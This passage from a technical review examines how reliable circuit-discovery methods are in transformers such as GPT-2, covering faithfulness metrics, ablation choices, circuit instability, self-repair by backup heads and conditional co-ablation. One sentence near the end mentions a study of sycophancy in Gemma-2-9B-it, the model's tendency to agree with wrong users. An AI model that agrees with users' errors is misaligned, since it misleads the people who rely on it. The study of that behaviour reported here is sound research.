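These circuit sizes are in different units. The greater-than and docstring circuits consist of whole heads, about eight of 144 and ten of 32 (the docstring count comes from the printed list that repeats head 1.4). The indirect-object circuit consists of heads at particular tokens. With 16 tokens there are 2,304 such units, so 0.4% is about nine of them, and the 26 heads found by hand are 1.1%.

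Strikingly few units beat random circuits many times their size, but the statistical support for this is unclear. Hsu and colleagues say they repeated the sampling ten times. If this means ten random circuits of each size, even ten wins out of ten would not be significant at the 5% level, because a circuit with a true win rate of 80% would win all ten 11% of the time. They also compared the most faithful of several CD-T circuits for each task with random circuits that were not selected in this way.

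Shi and colleagues suggest that if a circuit contains everything the model needs for a task, a random circuit should match its performance only by containing that circuit. A random 60% of GPT-2's heads contains a given set of eight only about 2% of the time, and the chance reaches 20% when the random circuit has about 82% of the heads. An ideal greater-than circuit of eight heads should therefore outperform random circuits at least 80% of the time until they contain about 82% of the heads, but CD-T's circuit did so only until they contained about 60%. This suggests that many random circuits do as well without containing all eight heads, perhaps because other heads can replace some of them.

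When Shi and colleagues ran the test on the hand-found circuits, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring circuit did so only when the random circuits contained 30%. These results are not directly comparable with CD-T's, because Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from connected paths from input to output, whereas Hsu and colleagues drew individual heads or head-token units.

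A knockout version of the test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All three hand-found circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and could share edges with it. Hsu and colleagues used only the faithfulness version, which tests whether CD-T's circuits are sufficient but not whether they are necessary.

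### The effect of leaving the MLPs running

Both GPT-2 circuits from CD-T contain only attention heads, and Hsu and colleagues leave every MLP running when they ablate the other heads. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's transformer blocks, so a circuit with 5.5% of the heads and all of the MLPs keeps more than two thirds of these weights.

This matters most for the greater-than task, because the MLPs make the comparison. Hanna and colleagues translated the output of the circuit's heads into scores for each next token, and found that the heads most strongly promote the start year, which is a wrong answer. MLPs 9 and 10 then promote the years after it. Patching only the direct path from MLP 10 to the output lowered performance by 56%. On this task, CD-T found that about eight heads are enough to deliver the start year to the MLPs, but it did not identify the components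 that compute "greater than".

The same condition applies to the indirect-object circuit, since GPT-2 cannot do that task without its later MLPs. The docstring circuit is the only exception, because its model has no MLPs.

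## How far a faithfulness score can be trusted

Much of the case for CD-T's circuits rests on faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. The score also depends on how the researchers ablate those components, which prompts they use and how they average the results. Even if a circuit scores perfectly, a different circuit might have done as well.

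### The choice of ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Some ablated whole components, while others ablated single connections. They also differed in the values they substituted, whether they treated token positions separately, and whether they started from clean or corrupted prompts.

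Miller and colleagues then varied the faithfulness test while keeping the circuit the same. They used the indirect-object circuit of 26 heads, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one sentence with random names instead of a mean | Lower |
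| Ablate at every token position instead of distinguishing between positions | Lower |
| Compute the replacement mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues specified the connections between the attention heads in their circuit and the token positions where each head matters. The test closest to their hypothesis therefore ablates all other connections and distinguishes between positions. On that test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%.

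Averaging the percentages for each prompt can give a different score from averaging the logit differences first, because a few prompts can dominate. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit keeps 89%. But the percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Some prompts in the real data scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

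Another circuit, for recalling which of three sports a player is known for, shows why the replacement values matter. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with means, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of another sport, the model was never right, because the replacement carried evidence for a wrong answer. A circuit has to overcome that evidence only in the second test.

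Zero ablation requires the circuit to do yet another task. It removes the information that the next word should be a name, which a mean over sentences with random names preserves, so a circuit that still works under zero ablation must include the components that supply this information. Miller and colleagues conclude that neither test is wrong, but that the ablation partly defines what the circuit has to do. Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same ablation.

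A faithfulness score also depends on whether the researcher keeps only the connections that a search selected or every outgoing connection of the components involved. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping all the outgoing connections raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. CD-T selects heads rather than connections, so its scores support claims about sets of heads but not about the routes between them.

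### New data and new settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit changes when the prompts change. They used EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients between two prompts, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For the bootstrap, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, so some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

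| How the data changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 56% | 44% |
| New datasets from the same source | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

The rows are not fully comparable because the paraphrases cover only two of the three tasks. The bootstrap is also meant to imitate drawing new data, but actual new data produced more stable circuits, so 56% may exaggerate the problem.

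A connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt, which is one source of instability. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching effect was often about half its mean. Estimating the effect with a gradient raised this ratio above one for many connections.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 connections and another returned 10. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often (on 19% and 20% of prompts), but the published overlap implies that they shared only three connections. The indirect-object circuits from the same model also overlapped little, but they had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, which mainly shows that the search had failed.

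Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tested only gradient-based methods but expect similar problems in any method that averages scores over a dataset and then applies a cut-off. CD-T does both, and its indirect-object circuit came from 25 sentences.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven kinds of choice, including the ablation, the performance measure and the search method, to produce 15,840 analyses of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement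 attributed the behaviour mainly to the early layers, and the next most common to the late layers.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but differences in size may explain much of this low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit with 10 connections can share at most 5% with one that has 200. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only on which layers mattered, the conclusions differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but two reasonable analysts would still disagree about which layers mattered in about a quarter of cases.

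Circuits with different connections might do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this in a copying task, where the model has to repeat a token that followed the same sequence earlier. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, but they worked on each other's prompts, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most word groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale found the opposite. The circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

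The copying study changed the words but used one search method throughout, whereas Mahale also changed the performance measure. About half of Mahale's surviving circuits had been judged by comprehensiveness, a knockout-type score. As the OR gate shows, a circuit that passes a knockout test can legitimately differ from one that passes a faithfulness test. The results suggest that circuits found in different ways are often not interchangeable, though those found in the same way may be.

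### Testing what a component computes

A circuit can be faithful even if the account of what its parts do is wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) separates claims that a component supports a behaviour from claims that a simpler model describes the network's computation. A CD-T circuit is only a claim of the first kind. The labels that Wang and colleagues gave attention heads, such as "name mover", also describe what the heads compute, so they need stricter tests.

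One such test is causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the experimenter replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads signal only whether the repeated name came first or second. In "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the repeated name came second. The experimenter replaces the heads' output on this sentence with their output on one that names Anna, then Paul, and repeats Paul. The model should favour "Mary" just as strongly if the hypothesis is right, but less strongly if the heads also signal which name to avoid. Ordinary ablation could not distinguish these cases, because it would remove the heads' signal in both.

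Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Even if a path can pass through at most one head and one MLP in each block, GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths. Researchers therefore often use simpler versions that test only whether a path matters, not what its components compute.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a complete algorithm. The analyst writes down the algorithm, for example "find the position of the repeated name, then output the other name", and assigns each of its variables to some of the network's activations. The analyst then takes two sentences that have the same names in the same order but repeat a different name. Copying the position variable from one sentence to the other changes the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John". Copying the activations assigned to that variable should change the network's answer in the same way.

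Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation under the swaps performed, but that researchers rarely reach this in practice.

### Many explanations can pass

More data and better estimates could reduce the instability that resampling reveals, but they would not help if several explanations fit a network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training networks small enough that they could check a vast number of explanations directly.

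Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they found about 536 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with their activations, or 45,543 in all.

Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to the network's activations with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

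Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers left out the largest circuits.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement because each spare connection, which a circuit can keep or lose without harm, doubles the number of perfect circuits. Six independent spare connections would turn one mechanism into 64 circuits. But spare connections do not explain how two different algorithms both passed a test designed to identify the right one.

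Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four functions. That gives some reason to hope that large models, which do many things with the same weights, have fewer alternative explanations. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can exhaustively search language models for circuits, so whether they have fewer explanations is still unknown.

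More flexible tests make faithfulness scores harder to trust. Interchange interventions need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and researchers often learn this map from data. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. A high score is therefore informative only if the map is simple enough that it could have failed to align the two.

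Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. The other is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit. Under either response, a faithful CD-T circuit is one set of heads that can support the behaviour, and calling it "the" circuit requires further evidence.

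### Interventions that create an effect

Sometimes an intervention changes the output through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch one direction in an activation vector and leave the rest unchanged.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the middle number plus the last. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the last number, because the middle one is always zero and the first has no connection to the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1, along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch exactly reproduces the output for input 5 without changing the last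 number, because it uses the difference in the disconnected first number to make the middle one nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that represents whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. The table shows how much of the logit difference disappeared when they patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They repeated the single-direction tests after removing the part of each direction that the weights applied to those activations map to zero. These are the MLP's output weights for the MLP direction, and weights in later components for the residual stream direction.

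| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | After removing the ignored part |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | – |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, which is suspicious because patching the whole MLP slightly improved performance. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output cannot normally transmit. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, as expected of a direction the model really uses.

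Wu and colleagues object that the test can reject good explanations. In the three-number network, the direction consisting only of the last number is clearly the right one. When they removed the part of it that the output weights ignore, patching along the rest had only 20% of the original effect, so this direction also looked like an illusion.

This result depends on whether what remains after the removal is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, but what remains is shorter. If it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it has the full effect, but the same is true of the illusory direction. The network has only one output, so both directions reduce to the same line once the ignored part is removed. The test therefore cannot distinguish the right direction from the illusory one in this network, whichever length is used.

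The GPT-2 evidence does not have this problem, because the test separated the two directions clearly. Wu and colleagues instead object that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. On balance, the experiment is a good reason to distrust directions that an optimiser finds inside an MLP. It is a weaker objection to patching whole heads, because that inserts an output the head really produced.

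Whole-component interventions can still push a network into states that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common methods: patching along an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching directions learned by an optimiser. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other, even when the model behaved as intended.

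Faithfulness tests involve unusually large interventions of this type. To test a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, researchers replace the outputs of the other 118 heads with their means, all at once. If a head outputs +1 on half of the sentences and −1 on the rest, its mean is 0, a value it never produces. The circuit's heads then receive inputs that did not occur in training. This is harmless if later components are unaffected by the change, but a low score may mean that the ablation disrupted the circuit, not that the circuit lacks an important head.

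### Removal, recovery and new inputs

Even when an intervention works as intended, its result depends on whether it removes a component's output or replaces it with the component's output from another prompt. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, explains the difference with a simplified model whose output is the sum of its components' contributions. Patching a component from prompt A into prompt B changes the model's output by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while removing it from B changes the output by its entire contribution on B.

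| Contribution on A | Contribution on B | Effect of patching A into B | Effect of removal from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +5 | +2 |

Neither effect limits the size of the other. Patching will make a component look irrelevant if it supplies the same necessary background on every prompt, and removal will do so if the component is inactive on B. Khemais looked for this pattern in five indirect-object examples in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. It appeared in most of them but was weak or absent in at least one, so the simplified model shows what can happen but doesn't reliably describe real networks.

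The choice of prompts also affects how closely two tests agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. On the indirect-object task, the two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but at only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured both removal and recovery. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, sequences of the letters B and C, and studied how the proportion of Bs shifted the model's preference between two answers. Removal is the share of this shift that disappears when they zero the chosen heads. Recovery is how closely they can reproduce the shift by replacing those heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the opposite proportion.

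| Order of the letters | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 91% | 97% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 66% | 76% |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% | 91% |
| Random | About 7 | 87% | 82% |

When all the Bs came first, a single head recovered 97% of the shift, but the other 383 heads and all the MLPs were still running. Li and colleagues therefore say recovery does not prove that the chosen heads form a sufficient subnetwork. Proving sufficiency would require ablating everything else, as faithfulness tests do. Denoising tests of a single component have the same limit.

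These scores also apply only to the prompts tested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or every bracket is properly nested. A string such as "))((" satisfies only the first. When a head was ablated, the effects on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effects on strings of this new kind.

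It was still often possible to predict which rule a model would follow by checking whether any of its heads attended to violations of the nesting rule on familiar strings. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted. A head can therefore help predict what a model will do without causing it, and a circuit that is faithful on template sentences may not explain the model's behaviour elsewhere.

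### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know which connections the program uses.

Even then, the right circuit can depend on the ablation. One Tracr network outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection seems unnecessary. The original evaluation of ACDC counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but searched with resample ablation, and so penalised methods for leaving it out. When Miller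 and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

Comparisons with hand-found circuits can have the same mismatch. On the greater-than task, CD-T replaced activations with means, while the researchers who found the circuit by hand replaced them with activations from other sentences. Some disagreement between the two circuits could therefore come from the different replacements.

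Larger benchmarks at least make methods comparable by fixing the tasks and measurements. InterpBench provides partly synthetic networks with known circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) also covers trained language models, for which no exact answer is available. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the version of EAP-IG that blends the two prompts' inputs had the best average result on this benchmark, and that other attribution methods were competitive. Such rankings still depend on the benchmark's choice of ablation.

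Compiled networks are also an easier test than real ones. Tracr keeps each of a program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of these networks contain no interactions between a component and the rest of the model. A method that assumes effects are additive can do well on them and still fail on GPT-2, where backup heads take over when others are removed.

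## What happens when several components are removed together

If every effect belonged to a single component, removing a group would reduce performance by the sum of the reductions from removing each member alone. Gong and colleagues tested this on two groups of heads in GPT-2 small: the name movers, which copy the right name to the output, and the backup name movers. They set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how far the logit difference fell from its normal value of 2.57.

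| Heads removed | Sum of the single costs | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of removing components roughly add up, but removing both groups lowers the logit difference by more than twice the sum of the groups' separate effects. The interaction between the groups is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, and the negative sign means that they duplicate each other. An analyst who removed only the three name movers would conclude that they supply about a tenth of the logit difference.

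This compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Gong and colleagues looked for its source by measuring how much each group of heads contributed directly to predicting the right name over the wrong one.

| Group | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11, but the other 133 heads, none of them labelled a backup, gained 1.17 in total. Much of that probably comes from head 10.7, a negative name mover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 after they ablated the name movers. A head can therefore contribute to self-repair just by no longer lowering the logit difference.

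Layer normalisation can also compensate, because removing a large contribution lowers the standard deviation it divides by, which enlarges the remaining contributions. Gong and colleagues tested this by fixing the denominators at their values in the intact model. The effect of the backup components still grew by about 80% as much as before, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth.

### What a single patch measures

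Interactions also affect experiments on one component. Call everything that reaches the later layers without passing through component M its bypass, B. In a patching experiment, M and B can each carry information from the clean or the corrupted prompt. Let Y(M, B) be the output when both are clean, Y(M) when only the component is, Y(B) when only the bypass is, and Y(∅) when neither is. Then

denoising effect = Y(M) − Y(∅)

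noising effect = Y(M, B) − Y(B)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives Y(M, B) − Y(M) − Y(B) + Y(∅), which is the interaction between M and B. Hence

noising effect = denoising effect + I(M, B)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the denoising effect as the component's own, because only the component carries clean information in that experiment. This choice is a convention, since noising also measures what the component adds, but with everything else intact rather than corrupted. The intact state is usually the one researchers want to explain.

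Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because whatever is already in the residual stream continues past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's output (δ_M), how far it moves the bypass (δ_B), and how sharply the later computation curves:

I(M, B) = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

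Here H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Suppose m and b are single numbers and the output is (m + b)². Both are 0 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run m is 2 and b is 3. The interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12, which is the second derivative, 2, times the distances m and b move, 2 and 3. If m moves twice as far, to 4, the interaction doubles to 24. If the output were 5(m + b), the interaction would be zero at any distance. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

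The next table gives their averages over 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences, where the corrupted sentence has three other names. Ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
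| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 can promote the right name without help, but it adds little in the intact model (2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294), where head 9.6 even appears harmful. By contrast, almost the whole effect of the S-inhibition, induction and previous-token heads is interaction, because they signal which name is repeated, and that signal is useless in a corrupted sentence where no name is repeated.

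Ranking heads by noising will undervalue the name movers and some backups, while ranking them by denoising will miss most of the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. The averages also hide large differences between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

### When the two rankings agree

The rankings agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly identical. In GPT-2 small, they correlated at 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.603 on a gender-bias task and to 0.513 on the greater-than task. It was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

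Choosing similar prompts reduces the interactions but can also hide components. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three other names. This is probably because a name is still repeated in the same place after the swap, so the induction heads' signal hardly changes. Close agreement between the two rankings is therefore not evidence that every important head ranks high in them.

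The two measurements also agree in most Tracr networks, where there are no measurable interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr networks from InterpBench. In 99 of them, no component had a measurable interaction with its bypass on any pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

### Interactions between groups

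By the same arithmetic, the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of its members' noising effects plus a correction for every pair and every larger subset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these corrections cross-interactions. Their cross-interaction for a pair has the opposite sign to I(A, B), so this report reverses the sign of their values for pairs.

Of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, 26 form the indirect-object circuit. Ablating those 26 lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction is 2.52, the amount by which the sum of the two separate effects exceeds the effect of ablating all the heads (4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68).

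The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 when the circuit works and subtract 1.08 when it doesn't. This pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. Neither a faithfulness test nor a knockout alone reveals this change of sign. The other heads depend on the circuit to be useful, as a positive interaction is usually taken to mean, but they also do harm without it.

Among pairs of heads, all 36 that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had positive interactions, from 0.004 to 0.503, as expected for successive steps in one chain. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had negative interactions, but these heads do not duplicate each other. A negative sign indicates duplication only if both components help. Here, the S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the negative name mover 10.7 more harmful. Head 10.7 lowers the logit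 difference by 1.25 when 8.6 works and by 0.62 when it doesn't, so their interaction is −1.25 + 0.62 = −0.63.

MLPs interact as well. On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs of GPT-2 small and measured the average logit of the later years minus that of the others. Removing MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. That is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, an interaction of −0.216. Scores for single MLPs would therefore understate how much MLPs 1 and 2 matter together. MLP 2 also partly duplicated MLP 3. MLP 0 had positive interactions with all three, which fits an earlier account of these layers as a chain.

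### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

To prove that a dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component, Gong and colleagues use an example that amounts to

output = a + (1 − a) · b

Here a is 1 when the primary component works and 0 when it doesn't, and b is the backup's activation. A third component, n, has no connection to the output. In the intact model, a, b and n are all 1.

The output is then 1 + 0 · b = 1, whatever b is. Removing b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − a = 0. Removing n also changes nothing, and its gradient is also zero, so these measurements do not distinguish b from n in the intact model. Once the primary component a is removed, the output equals b, so removing b now lowers it by 1, while removing n still changes nothing.

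The proof covers a fully dormant backup and scores that use only a component's own measurements. It leaves open whether a score that compares components could succeed on the intact model.

### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues derive from this, conditional co-ablation, measures how much a component's effect grows when others are missing:

1. Remove each candidate from the intact model and measure how much the logits change.
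2. Remove a chosen primary set, such as the three name movers.
3. Remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by the second change minus the first.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, lowering one logit by 2 gives a size of 1. Lowering both by 2 gives 0, because the probabilities stay the same. The growth reflects every interaction between the candidate and the primary set, including those among three or more heads, so the method doesn't have to test each subset separately. With 141 candidates, it needs 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the ordinary one.

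The table shows how well different scores separated the eight backups from the other 133 candidates.

| Score | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based attribution score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the best gradient-based score | 0.938 |
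| Co-activation with the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured, since gradients do almost as well as ablation once the comparison is made. Surprisingly, co-activation also helps identify these backups, and it needs no ablation. It measures whether a head's output grows and shrinks with the name movers' outputs across prompts. This is consistent with the proof because co-activation compares heads with one another. The intact model therefore contains information about these backups that single-head scores do not use.

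The AUC of 0.941 also gives a more favourable impression than the top of the ranking, where only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups. The other four may be backups that earlier work missed, or they may be false positives.

### Controls and other models

To test whether removing any three important heads makes other heads matter more, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The method's results therefore depend on which heads are removed, not just on how badly their removal disturbs the model.

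All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method that merely favoured late heads would score well. Among heads in those layers alone, the AUC was still 0.909. The test is also partly circular, because earlier researchers had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues used a second reference set, based only on what heads attend to and write in the intact model. It contained five heads, three of them documented backups, and the AUC was 0.983.

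To test whether the selected heads compensate for the name movers, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values in the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they fixed random heads instead and 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups. This is good evidence that the selected heads compensate for the missing ones.

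Another test is less convincing. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, although they describe the match as close.

Researchers have not documented backups in any other model, so the evidence from other models is indirect. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated random sequence. For each method, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by that method. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing random ones. But the best gradient-based scores from the intact models did about as well on average (6.9 times the damage of random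 heads, compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation). Any set of important heads would do well on this test, whether or not they are backups.

A more specific test measured how much each head contributed to the repair, using four kinds of primary set and three prompt templates. The scores correlated positively with this contribution in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The evidence for conditional co-ablation is therefore strong for one circuit in GPT-2 small and weak elsewhere.

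Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found signs of joint effects in their study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. Ablating heads 22.9 and 22.3 together did much more damage than ablating either alone, which they call synergy. For other pairs, ablating the second head added little damage, which they call redundancy. These labels can reverse when the interaction is defined on the output, because damage above the sum of the single effects then gives a negative interaction, as with the name movers and their backups, and damage below the sum gives a positive one.

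### Every subset of ten heads

Testing only selected groups of components leaves most combinations unexamined. Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination of ten heads in the indirect-object circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one induction, one duplicate-token and one previous-token head. Each head was either left working or replaced by its mean, which gives 1,024 combinations. Running these on five sets of 30 prompts took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

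Each head can be added to 512 combinations of the other nine. The table shows how much it raised the logit difference.

| Head | Group | Smallest gain | Gain with the other nine ablated | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
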